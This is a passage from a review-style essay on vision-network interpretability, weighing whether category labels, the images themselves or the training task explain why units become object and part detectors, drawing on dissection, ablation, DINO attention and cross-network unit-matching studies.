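In a second experiment, for every unit in the last convolutional layer and every kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten images of that object that activated the unit most. On average, 7% of the units responded consistently to a part of the object, while 78% responded to nothing the annotators could identify. The researchers then switched off one unit at a time. For each kind of object, about nine of the 256 units stood out as important to the network's score, and 40% of those were part units. Part units were therefore much more likely than other units to matter to the classifier.

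The kind of label also mattered. The best combinations of units in the last convolutional layer scored an average of 24.2 in the network trained to find objects, 23.2 in one trained only on ImageNet's categories, and 18.1 in one trained on scenes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a network seems to learn parts "to the degree it needs them". Crowdworkers in the 2014 study also found more part units in the ImageNet network than in the Places network.

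### Labels against twelve self-supervised tasks

All of those networks had labels of some kind. The first broad comparison with networks that had none came in 2017, when Bau and colleagues ran network dissection on both kinds. In their longer account, Zhou and colleagues compared supervised networks with networks trained on twelve self-supervised tasks:

| What the target came from | Tasks |
|---|---|
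| Still images | Predicting the context of a patch; solving jigsaw puzzles; filling in missing regions; colouring grey images; predicting some colour channels from others |
| Video or camera motion | Predicting the camera's own motion; learning from movement; putting frames in order; tracking patches; aligning object-like regions; tracking patterns that stay the same |
| Sound | Predicting the background sound from video frames |

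All the self-supervised networks used AlexNet or a close variant, except one that tracked unchanging patterns in video and used the deeper VGG. The supervised AlexNets were trained on ImageNet, Places or both. Dissection covered each network's last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common.

The AlexNet trained on the 365-category version of Places had the most unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and Bau and colleagues state on the project's website that none of them came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. Object detectors outnumbered texture detectors in a supervised AlexNet trained on an earlier version of Places. Of the 194 units that raters had found describable in that network, dissection labelled 114 as objects, 23 as textures, 21 as scenes, 16 as parts, 12 as colours and 8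 as materials.

Scores for individual units show that the difference was one of degree. The slides for a talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, list some examples. In the network that predicted sound, one unit matched cars with an IoU of 0.063 and another matched heads with 0.061. Both pass the 0.04 cut-off for detectors, but a car unit in the AlexNet trained on Places scored 0.13. In the colorization network, a unit for banded textures also scored 0.13, while units for trees and heads scored 0.039 and 0.038, just below the cut-off.

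One explanation offered with the comparison is that units represent whatever the training task requires. Detecting people and cars helps a network predict sound, since both make noise, and a network that solves jigsaw puzzles has to fit the parts of objects together. Some object and part detectors did appear in both networks. Textures may be enough for colouring a grey photograph or tracking a patch. The colorization network also had almost no colour detectors, as would be expected of a network that saw only grey images. If this explanation is right, predicting labels is just one of many tasks that can make object detectors useful.

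Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on photographs from COCO, a collection with five captions per image. The ResNet passed its features to a language network that wrote the caption. Many object detectors appeared in the ResNet's last convolutional layer. Captions name objects, so this supports the view that human descriptions encourage object detectors even without a fixed list of categories. But ResNets had more detectors than AlexNet when both were trained on the same labels, so some of the difference between this network and the self-supervised ones probably comes from the architecture.

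### Changing the labels

If labels shape what units detect, training a network on new labels should change its detectors. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. One unit that had detected white dogs ended up detecting waterfalls. During the retraining, the concepts that best matched it included "white" and "crystalline", so it seems to have kept its preference for white things but lost the one for dogs. Two other dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which are common in Places categories such as "pasture" and "corral". When the team instead retrained a Places network on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors.

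More than half of the units kept their concept, 139 of 256 in the first case and 135 in the second. The team sorted the 117 units that changed in the move to Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the two concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar kind of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

New training therefore seems to adapt existing units to related uses instead of starting again. It is less clear whether the labels caused this, because the photographs changed too. ImageNet contains many more dogs than Places, so a self-supervised network moved from ImageNet to Places might also have lost some of its dog units. Retraining on the same photographs with different labels would separate the two causes.

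### Object detectors without object labels

The AlexNet trained on Places is also a problem for the simplest version of the case for labels. Its labels named scenes, but crowdworkers in the 2014 study found more object units in it than in the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, whose labels name objects. For each unit, the workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, with the relevant region marked. They named the common theme and rejected the images that did not fit. The study counted a unit only if more than 75% of its images fit the theme.

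Later counts by network dissection agree for AlexNet, but the difference nearly disappears in a ResNet, a much deeper design with more units in its last convolutional layer. The slides by Zhou and colleagues give these figures for objects alone:

| Network | Trained on | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
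| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |

The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object detectors in total, but they detect fewer distinct objects. The test's vocabulary may partly explain this, because units for many dog breeds all count as detectors of the single object "dog".

Scene labels can still explain why these units form. In the 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues removed regions from photographs one by one, as long as the network still recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, compared with 28% for walls and 21% for windows. Bookcases remained in 96% of the bookstores. The network evidently used objects to identify scenes, so training with a label such as "bedroom" encouraged it to detect beds.

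The same study compared two explanations for why the network formed units for some objects rather than others. The network might form units for the objects that appear most often, or for those that best distinguish one scene from another. The researchers used photographs in which people had outlined every object to measure how common each object was and for how many scene categories it was the most informative clue. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was and at 0.84 with how informative it was. This is some of the best evidence that labels influence which detectors form, because both figures come from one network and one set of photographs. Still, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and the researchers could not rule out that textures or parts also contribute to recognising scenes.

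Labels can favour a concept without naming it. Training with the label "bedroom" rewards a network for detecting beds, but the label does not indicate which pixels belong to the bed or that beds in different rooms are the same kind of thing. The network has to learn both from regularities in the photographs. This makes the case for labels more modest, since they may only determine which of the many regularities in the images the network develops units to detect. If so, another task that made objects useful could have the same effect.

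### Removing units from a scene classifier

A unit can match a concept without contributing anything to the network's decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether matching units contributed in a VGG-16 trained on the 365 scene categories of Places. They used an updated form of dissection, with a segmentation program in place of human-drawn outlines and a mask covering the top 1% of a unit's responses. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

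One of these units detects airplanes. Five of the scene categories involve aviation, such as "runway" and "hangar", but their photographs do not always show an airplane, and none of the labels is "airplane". On ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, a simple threshold on the unit's response separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting the two groups equally. But airplanes are rare in ImageNet, so most of the images above the threshold would probably be false alarms, as Gale and colleagues found for similar units.

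The researchers measured what the units contribute by setting their outputs to zero without retraining the network. They then tested how well the network could tell one type of scene from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed (of 512) | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
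|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without those 20 units, the network could barely recognise ski resorts but classified other scenes almost as well as before. On average across categories, removing the 20 most important units for a category lowered accuracy on that category to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

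These results help explain why earlier work found that removing units selective for one category did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. That finding cast doubt on whether such units matter, but a large loss in one category can have little effect on an average over hundreds. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at categories one at a time and found that highly selective units do matter for individual categories.

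In the VGG-16, the units that matched concepts best also tended to be important for many categories. This is expected if training with labels favours reusable clues, since a unit that detects snow helps identify several kinds of winter scene. Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors are not a coincidence and that they break scene classification into simpler problems.

The experiment shows that the trained network uses these units to predict labels, but it doesn't show that the network needed labels to form them. A network trained without labels might also form a snow unit, and a classifier built on that network would probably rely on the unit too.

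### Poor training as an alternative explanation

That leaves the 2017 comparison as the main evidence that networks without labels lack object detectors, but it has a serious weakness because the self-supervised networks performed worse overall. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last-layer features of each network and tested it on several collections of photographs. The features from supervised networks did much better, and networks with more object detectors generally had higher accuracy. The self-supervised networks formed a separate cluster with lower accuracy and fewer object detectors. Their missing object detectors could therefore be due to the missing labels or to training tasks that taught the networks little in general.

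Those tasks were weak compared with later methods. The AlexNet trained on ImageNet's labels in the 2014 study classified 57.4% of images correctly, while DINO's frozen features reached 78.3% in 2021. The architectures differ, and DINO's result doesn't measure what single units detect, but it does mean that the networks of 2017 are a poor guide to what a network can learn without labels. Later comparisons use DINOv2 and masked autoencoders instead.

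Poor training can also limit a network that has labels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained one AlexNet to find objects, starting from random weights. Its labels included boxes around every object, but its average score for parts was 18.2, compared with 24.2 for the network trained on ImageNet first. They attribute the difference to the small size of the dataset. The network that started from random weights scored about the same as the one trained only on scene labels.

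A shortage of object detectors is not a reliable sign that a network was trained without labels, because technical settings can also change the mix of detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on Places without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. It had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard version, the same shift they saw in self-supervised networks, even though it was trained with the same labels and was nearly as accurate (49.2% compared with 50.0%). Adding batch normalization, which rescales the responses in each layer during training, raised accuracy slightly to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors.

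In the second half of their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues dissected a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn random numbers into images that resemble its training photographs. This one had learned to generate kitchens without any labels. One of its middle layers contained 19 units that matched objects, 41 that matched parts, six that matched colours and one that matched a material. The strength of one window unit's response predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the generated picture would contain a large window. Units in a generator help to draw objects rather than detect them, so these counts are not directly comparable with a classifier's. The results do show that units for ovens, chairs and windows can form in a network that has no categories to predict, although all of its training photographs came from a collection of kitchens.

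## The case that images alone produce object and part detectors

If images alone are enough to produce object and part detectors, these detectors should form even in networks that aren't trained to predict categories. A network trained on images without one kind of object should not form a detector for it. Networks trained on different tasks should also develop many of the same units, because they learned from pictures of the same world.

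### Face and cat units trained on video frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, which predates network dissection, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could develop a face detector from images that nobody had sorted into faces and non-faces. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

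The network repeats the same stage three times. A stage begins with filters that each cover 18 by 18 positions of its input. Pooling units then combine the responses of neighbouring filters, which makes them less sensitive to small changes in the image, and a last step rescales each response relative to those around it. Unlike a convolutional network, this one learns separate weights for every position, and it has about a billion of them. Training minimises the following loss for each stage:

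$$\sum_i \left( \lVert W_2 W_1^\top x_i - x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j (W_1^\top x_i)^2} \right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stage's input for image $i$, $W_1$ holds the filters, and $W_2$ holds the weights that rebuild the input from the filters' responses. $H_j$ adds up the squared responses of the filters that belong to pooling unit $j$, and $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Neither term of the loss is specific to faces. The first is small when the stage preserves the information in its input. The second is small when few pooling units are active at once, which encourages each of them to group filters with similar preferences.

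Le and colleagues then used 37,000 test images to look for a face unit. Of these, 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed objects from ImageNet. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. They repeated the test for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images.

| What they tested | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
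|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" to every image | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as a filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best unit in the highest layer | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

Answering "no" every time is wrong for 35.2% of the images. The best face unit was wrong for 18.3%, so it removed about half of those errors, while the best cat unit removed a little over a quarter. Neither unit is close to a reliable detector. The accuracies are also slightly inflated, because Le and colleagues chose the best unit and its threshold using the same images on which they measured its accuracy. But the untrained network had the same advantage and reached only 67.0% for faces.

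A more serious concern is that the faces and the other objects came from different collections, so a unit could score well by responding to some other difference between the collections. A single image patch scored 74.0%, which suggests that this made the test partly easy. Other checks support the idea that the unit detects faces. The test images that activated it most strongly showed faces, and so did an image synthesised to activate it. In small tests with ten faces, its response also persisted when the researchers rescaled the face, shifted it or turned the head.

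In the most informative experiment, Le and colleagues used a standard face-detection program to remove every training frame with a face in it, then trained the network again. The accuracy of the best unit fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the image patch. Zhou and colleagues had changed both the photographs and the labels when they moved a network from ImageNet to Places. Le and colleagues used no labels and kept the architecture and the task the same, and they found that the face unit depended on whether the training images included faces.

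However, a network's design evidently also affects whether it learns a face unit from its images. Two more conventional deep autoencoders reached only 72.3% and 70.9% on faces, and the main network fell to 78.5% without the rescaling steps.

### Object outlines in DINO's attention maps

DINO renewed interest in objects learned without labels. Caron and colleagues found that the CLS token's attention maps in the last block often followed the outline of the main object. Different heads attended to different regions, including small or partly hidden ones. They report that this information did not emerge as clearly in supervised transformers or in convolutional networks.

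*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* measured the effect by keeping the patches that received the most attention, up to 60% of the total attention, and comparing the resulting masks with human-drawn outlines from the PASCAL dataset. The masks from DINO had an IoU of 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a supervised transformer.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If a head spread its attention evenly, its mask would cover 60% of the image. A random mask of that size and an object that fills 30% of the image would overlap on 18% of the image and together cover 72%, giving an IoU of 25%. This is only a rough guide because real objects vary in size, but it suggests that the supervised network's last block outlined objects little better than chance.

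That comparison covers only the last block. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured the overlap with outlines from the PartImageNet dataset at every layer of several vision transformers. The masks from a supervised classifier and from CLIP were much worse than those from self-supervised networks in the later layers, but more comparable in the early and middle layers. A supervised transformer may therefore separate objects from their background and then lose the distinction in its last layers, where it has to produce a category for the whole image.

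*Teaching Matters* also found that masks from other self-supervised networks could overlap with objects about as well as DINO's. These networks included MAE, BEiT (which, like MAE, learns by filling in hidden patches) and MoCo (which learns to tell images apart). Their training tasks are quite different, so the similarity supports the view that the outlines come from the images.

### Parts that match across animals

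Outlining an object doesn't require distinguishing its parts. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) examined parts by comparing a DINO transformer with a supervised one. The two had the same architecture and training photographs and differed only in how they were trained, so the comparison is close to ideal.

One study compared DINO with a supervised network on 50 photographs of five kinds of animal, with human-drawn outlines of the parts. The researchers extracted the key vector of every patch from each network's last block and plotted the vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. DINO's vectors grouped mainly by body part, even across different animals, while the supervised network's vectors grouped mostly by animal.

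This is nearly the opposite of what the simplest case for labels predicts. It may be because a classifier is trained to give the same answer, "cat", for a paw or an ear, so its training does little to keep them apart in its last block. A map of 50 photographs is suggestive at most, and t-SNE can exaggerate how cleanly groups separate. But Amir and colleagues also put DINO's features to practical use by clustering the vectors from several images, using attention maps to discard the background clusters, and clustering the remaining vectors again.

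The second round of clusters corresponded to parts, without any further training. Given one picture of a bicycle and one of a unicycle, the method consistently found the tyres, spokes, frame and saddle in both. It also matched parts between a cat and a tiger, and across a test set of 1,500 animal faces. DINO's features therefore contain information about parts that carries over between categories, although no human had labelled a cat's ear and a dog's ear as the same kind of thing.

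### Object information across layers and heads

Most of this work used only the last block. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) looked at every head in every block. They argue that the CLS token is a poor guide to objects because it summarises the whole image, including the background. Their method, Object-DINO, compares the patches with one another instead of using the CLS token.

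For each head, the method scales the patches' queries to length one and computes the similarity of every pair of patches, then does the same for the keys and the values:

$$A_r = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{r}\,\tilde{r}^\top}{\tau}\right), \qquad r \in \{q, k, v\}$$

Here $\tilde{r}$ stacks the scaled vectors of all patches and $\tau$ is a temperature. The average of the three tables describes how that head groups the patches of an image. Object-DINO sorts all heads into five clusters by these averages and selects the cluster with the most heads from the last block, where earlier work found the clearest object information.

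On 4,000 photographs from COCO, four of the twelve heads in the last block usually fell outside the selected cluster, while many heads from the three or four blocks before it fell inside. Rawlekar and colleagues tested whether the selected heads help to find objects. They used TokenCut, an existing program that separates an image into object and background by grouping similar patches, and counted the images in which its box overlapped a true object's box with an IoU above 0.5. This table shows the results for DINOv3:

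| Heads that TokenCut used | PASCAL VOC 2007 | PASCAL VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads in the last block | 26.0% | 30.3% | 19.8% |
| Selected heads in the last block | 27.5% | 31.4% | 20.5% |
| Selected heads in all blocks | 30.8% | 36.0% | 23.4% |

Most of the improvement came from heads outside the last block. The gains were larger with DINOv2, from 16.2% to 25.7% on the first dataset and from 18.3% to 30.7% on the second. Even so, the method located an object in at most 36% of the images in any dataset, and it separates foreground from background but does not distinguish individual objects.

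Rawlekar and colleagues found a similar spread of object information in an MAE, but its maps were much noisier and included more background. They did not test a supervised network, so their results show where self-supervised transformers hold object information but not whether labels would have changed it.

### From attention maps to units

These results for transformers don't establish that DINO has individual units that detect objects. In the smaller DINO networks, a head compares a query and a key of 64 numbers each by multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products. The sum can be high exactly where a dog is, even if none of the 64 numbers tracks the dog by itself. The part clusters found by Amir and colleagues also depend on entire vectors, and Object-DINO combines many heads.

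The maps also don't show what the object is. A head that outlines a dog in one photograph and a boat in the next would score well on the overlap test, but it detects whatever stands out, so dissection would not count it as a detector for dogs or boats. These results are good evidence that a network can separate objects and parts without labels, but weaker evidence that it has units for particular kinds of object. Le and colleagues did test individual units, though in a network very unlike DINO.

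### A supervised transformer that also outlines objects

*Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) gives evidence that labels don't prevent a network from learning to outline objects, despite the contrast between DINO and supervised transformers. The paper tests a design called CRATE, which resembles a vision transformer but has layers explicitly designed to find a compact description of the data, in which the patches lie near a small number of simple, low-dimensional structures. After ordinary training on category labels, CRATE's attention maps outlined whole objects and their parts.

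*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), a longer account, compares CRATE with an ordinary vision transformer, both trained with labels. CRATE was better at locating and outlining objects. The researchers conclude that this ability requires neither self-supervised learning nor the special components of DINO, such as its teacher network.

CRATE therefore suggests that a network can outline objects well even when trained with labels, contrary to what some readers might conclude from DINO. The case for images largely stands, because it requires only that labels are unnecessary, which DINO's maps show for outlines. It is compatible with the same structure forming in a classifier. CRATE is more troublesome for comparisons between one supervised network and one self-supervised network. If a change of design can make a supervised network outline objects, a difference between the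 two may show how labels affect a particular design, and little about their effect in general.

### Matching units between networks

A more direct test of the case for images is to look for the same units in networks trained in different ways. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did this for eight networks. Five take images as input: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained with DINO, an MAE, and a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, generate images.

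The method doesn't need a list of concepts or human-drawn outlines. One of the generators produces a set of images, and the five other networks process them. The method records the response map of every unit in every network, including the generator's units as they produce each image. When two maps differ in size, it enlarges the smaller one so that their positions correspond.

The next step is to compare each of the generator's units with each unit of another network. For unit $j$ in the first and unit $k$ in the second, the method computes the Pearson correlation over all images $i$ and positions $p$:

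$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,p} \frac{\bigl(A_j(x_i)_p - \mu_j\bigr)\bigl(B_k(x_i)_p - \mu_k\bigr)}{\sigma_j\,\sigma_k}$$

In this formula, $A_j(x_i)_p$ and $B_k(x_i)_p$ are the two units' responses, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each unit's responses, and $N$ is the number of images times the number of positions. The correlation is 1 if the two units' responses rise and fall together everywhere, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because the formula subtracts each unit's average and divides by its standard deviation, it doesn't matter if one unit's responses are generally larger than the other's.

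*Rosetta Neurons* keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five closest matches. The match must be mutual because every unit has some closest match, however weak. Suppose a nose unit in DINO correlates best with a face unit in the generator, at 0.5, but that face unit correlates at 0.8 with a face unit in DINO. If only the single closest match counted, the first pair would be dropped and the second kept, provided that DINO's face unit also correlated best with the generator's.

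The method repeats this for each of the five networks and keeps the generator units that have a match in all five. Some of these units are near-duplicates, such as several that respond to edges, so the method puts two matches in one cluster if their generator units pass the same mutual-matching test with each other. Each cluster counts as one shared concept.

### About fifty shared concepts

Using 1,600 generated images, *Rosetta Neurons* typically found around 50 concepts for each set of images and networks. For ImageNet's category "tench", a fish that often appears in an angler's hands, the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt as well as the fish. Other concepts were contours, shading and skin tone, which are harder to describe as objects or parts.

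This is the strongest evidence so far for nameable units in modern self-supervised networks. The collection includes a concept only if both DINO networks and the MAE have a matching unit for it, and none of these networks learned from labels. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, the method doesn't favor regularities that have names over those that don't.

But the collection only describes how the units respond to a narrow set of images. If every picture shows a fish, and perhaps someone holding it, a unit that responds to any rounded, skin-coloured region could look like a head unit. The same unit might respond to lamps in pictures of bedrooms. In one such case, a concept seemed to stand for hats, but the researchers synthesised more images to match it and found that it stood for the colour red.

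Two units can also correlate because both respond to context rather than to the part itself. In one picture where a dog's tongue wasn't visible, a tongue concept was active in both StyleGAN-XL and a DINO network where the tongue would normally be. Another weakness is that the rule for choosing partners ranks candidates without setting a minimum correlation, so two units can match despite a low correlation if each is the other's best candidate.

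### How the number of matches grows

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in much larger networks. The image networks had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters and came from OpenCLIP (open versions of CLIP), DINOv2 and Pixio (a family of masked autoencoders). The researchers paired each one with a similarly sized diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. They used 50,000 generated images and a stricter rule, which required each unit to be the other's closest partner.

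The number of matches $R$ followed a power law in the average number of units $x$ in the two networks:

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has $10^{0.6}$, or about 4, times as many matches, so the share of units with a match falls to about 40% of its original value. For example, if 1,000 of 40,000 units (2.5%) had a match, about 4,000 of 400,000 (1%) would have one. At 0.5, the number of matches would grow by a factor of 3.2 and the share would fall to 32% of its original value. At 0.7, the number would grow by a factor of 5 and the share would fall to 50%.

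Two control experiments suggest that most matches are not accidents of the method. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow consistently. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one network's responses, so that the method compared responses to different parts of different images, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The growth therefore depends on trained networks responding similarly to the same images.

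The exact exponents are less certain. The DINOv2 curve is based on three pairs of networks, and the OpenCLIP and Pixio curves on five each. A power law can fit so few points closely, so the reported fits ($R^2$ of around 0.99) are weaker evidence than they seem. The larger pairs also use diffusion models from different families, so they differ in more than size.

Dravid and colleagues explain the growth by supposing that there are more regularities worth representing than there are units. They rank these features by importance, so that the feature of rank $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly one unit represents the feature, without interference from others. A network with $N$ units then divides a limited budget among the features:

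$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The logarithm means that each further improvement to an already clean unit is worth less. The best solution is

$$s_r = \max\!\left(\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1,\; 0\right), \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

Important features, with ranks well below $r_0$, each get a clean unit, and the rest share units. The number of clean units grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.7. Clean units are the ones likely to have a match in another network, because each network mixes the less important features differently.

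The theory does not fix $\beta$ in advance, so the measured exponents hardly test it. A more demanding prediction is that as networks grow, matched units should become more selective and the others should not. Dravid and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-5.4, a model that can interpret images, the 20 images that excited a unit most, with its response maps, and asking whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, the proportion of matched units that passed rose with network size, while the proportion of other units that passed fell. The same pattern appeared in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models, so it does not depend on training with captions.

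GPT-5.4's judgements contain real information about the units. Given the 20 images, it could also predict which of ten new images would excite the unit, with 79% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. But a unit could pass by responding to any consistent feature, including stripes, curved edges and glossy surfaces, so a unit that passes is selective but may not be an object or part detector.

DINOv3 did not follow the pattern, because its matches did not grow steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that Gram anchoring, an extra constraint in its training, is the cause. If they are right, changing the training method can alter which units a network shares with others, even when it still learns without labels.

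### Whether the shared concepts belong to the visual world

*Rosetta Neurons* concludes that some visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world" and that different networks can learn them without labels. The matches support the second claim better than the first. Networks could share concepts because the world contains them or because they learned from the same photographs.

Most of the networks in *Rosetta Neurons* (the ResNet-50, both DINO networks, the MAE, BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL) learned from ImageNet, whose pictures people had collected category by category. Only CLIP and StyleGAN2 used other collections. If ImageNet contains unusually many centred, clearly visible dogs, every network trained on it could develop dog units, and their agreement would partly reflect how people built the dataset.

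Labels may also have had an influence through the generators. The collections of concepts for ImageNet are each specific to a single category, such as "tench", "espresso" or a breed of dog called the briard. This implies that the researchers could generate images of a chosen category, which normally requires a generator trained with category labels. The labels would not have affected the units in DINO or MAE, but they could have affected which of those units had a match and were therefore included in the collection.

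StyleGAN2 is better evidence for the claim. One version was trained only on pictures of cats and another only on pictures of horses, so neither had categories to tell apart. The cat version still shared concepts with other networks, including noses and ears. Category labels are very unlikely to have produced the units for these concepts in the generator, although people did choose to train it on cats.

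The networks in the 2026 study had more varied training data, so a shared dataset is a less likely explanation for their matches. But Dravid and colleagues produced their test images by giving the diffusion models ImageNet's 1,000 labels, with equal numbers of images for each. This gave them many more chances to detect matches between units that respond to common ImageNet objects than between units that respond to things rare in those categories. The set of matches therefore depends partly on human categories, even for networks trained without them.

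Dravid and colleagues checked whether generated images made a difference. They matched an OpenCLIP network with a DINOv2 network twice, once on real photographs and once on generated images. The generated images yielded about 93% as many matches, and roughly 80% of all distinct matches appeared in both sets. Generated images therefore seem an adequate substitute for real ones. The check does not show what would happen with images chosen without regard to ImageNet's categories.

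It does show that two image networks can be compared without a generator. A stricter test could therefore compare a DINO network directly with an MAE. The two networks would be trained on separate image collections and compared on a third, none of them assembled by category. If units for heads or wheels still matched, neither category labels nor shared photographs could explain the match.

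## The case that the training task decides which detectors form

If the training task decides which detectors form, a network will develop a unit for dogs or wheels when one helps with the task, whether or not people supplied the targets. The self-supervised networks of 2017 were early evidence suggesting this. The one trained to predict sound had units for cars and heads, and the one trained to colour grey photographs had almost no units for colours.

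The argument rests on how training adjusts a unit. Let $w$ be one of the weights that feed into unit $k$, and let $a_k(p)$ be the unit's response at position $p$. Each training step changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k(p)}\,\frac{\partial a_k(p)}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The second factor depends on the image and on the layers before the unit. The first factor measures how the unit's response affects the loss $L$, and it depends on the task. If a stronger response to wheels would lower the loss, training strengthens that response. If it would make no difference to the loss, training gives the unit no reason to respond to wheels, however many wheels the photographs contain.

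The explanation is hard to refute in this general form, because training lowers the loss of every network that learns anything. It becomes testable when it predicts differences between networks. If it is right, self-supervised networks trained on different tasks should differ from one another about as much as they differ from classifiers, and changing the task should change what a network learns even when the architecture and photographs stay the same.

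### Naming the units of four transformers

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compares the units of four vision transformers: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, an MAE and CLIP. It examines the 768 MLP outputs in each of the 12 blocks, or 9,216 units per network. It names the units with CLIP-Dissect, using 113,305 images from ImageNet and Broden and a list of 20,000 common English words.

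Many units have no clear meaning, so the researchers kept only those whose label scored above the average for their layer. The remaining labels contained 1,450 different words. They sorted these words into nine categories using two chatbots and some manual correction. The largest categories were objects and machines (449 words), places and buildings (270), and natural elements and organisms, including animals (254).

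All four networks followed the same broad pattern. Colours were the main category in the first block and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated towards the end. The number of different concepts rose from fewer than 100 in early blocks to about twice as many in late ones. Early blocks had fewer because many of their units shared a label. For example, 19 units in the supervised network's first block were labelled "green".

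Within this pattern, the networks differed in several ways:

- The supervised network tended to have the most distinct concepts and the MAE the fewest.
- In its middle blocks, the MAE had almost half of its labelled units in the category of textures and materials, a larger share than the other networks.
- DINOv2 gained many new concepts in its last block, where its share of units for objects and machines also rose steeply.
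- DINOv2 and the supervised network both had a very high share of units for animals and other natural things in late blocks.
- About a quarter of CLIP's labelled units in late blocks stood for activities, a category that includes "golf" and "cooking".

These differences fit the task explanation fairly well. Neither DINOv2 nor the MAE learned from labels, but DINOv2 resembled the classifier in its emphasis on animals, while the MAE stood out for textures, which should help it fill in missing pixels. But object units became more common towards the end of the MAE, as they did in the other networks, and this shared pattern fits the case for images just as well. The training task seems to have affected how many units each network had for a kind of concept more than whether it had any.

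Dorszewski and colleagues also changed the task directly, by retraining the supervised network, DINOv2 and CLIP to distinguish either 200 species of bird or eight types of blood cell. The number of different concepts in late blocks generally fell. After training on blood cells, the networks had more units for colours and textures and fewer for objects, activities and natural things. After training on birds, CLIP's late blocks had many more units for natural things, while DINOv2 and the supervised network hardly changed. Their units may already have suited the task, since they classified the birds more accurately (87% and 84%) than CLIP did (80%). However, the photographs changed along with the labels, as they did when AlexNet was moved from ImageNet to Places.

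### The cut-off and the training images

The count of distinct concepts is less informative than it looks, because Dorszewski and colleagues used a different cut-off for every layer. If every score in a layer were half as high, the average would halve too, and exactly the same units would pass. This makes the categories easier to compare across networks, but it also gives every network a similar number of labelled units. The training images differed as well:

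| Network | Training images | Average cut-off | Labelled units per block (of 768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 14 million, from ImageNet-21k | 0.17 | 317 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 0.21 | 323 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with captions | 0.17 | 309 |
| MAE | 1.3 million, from ImageNet | 0.17 | 331 |

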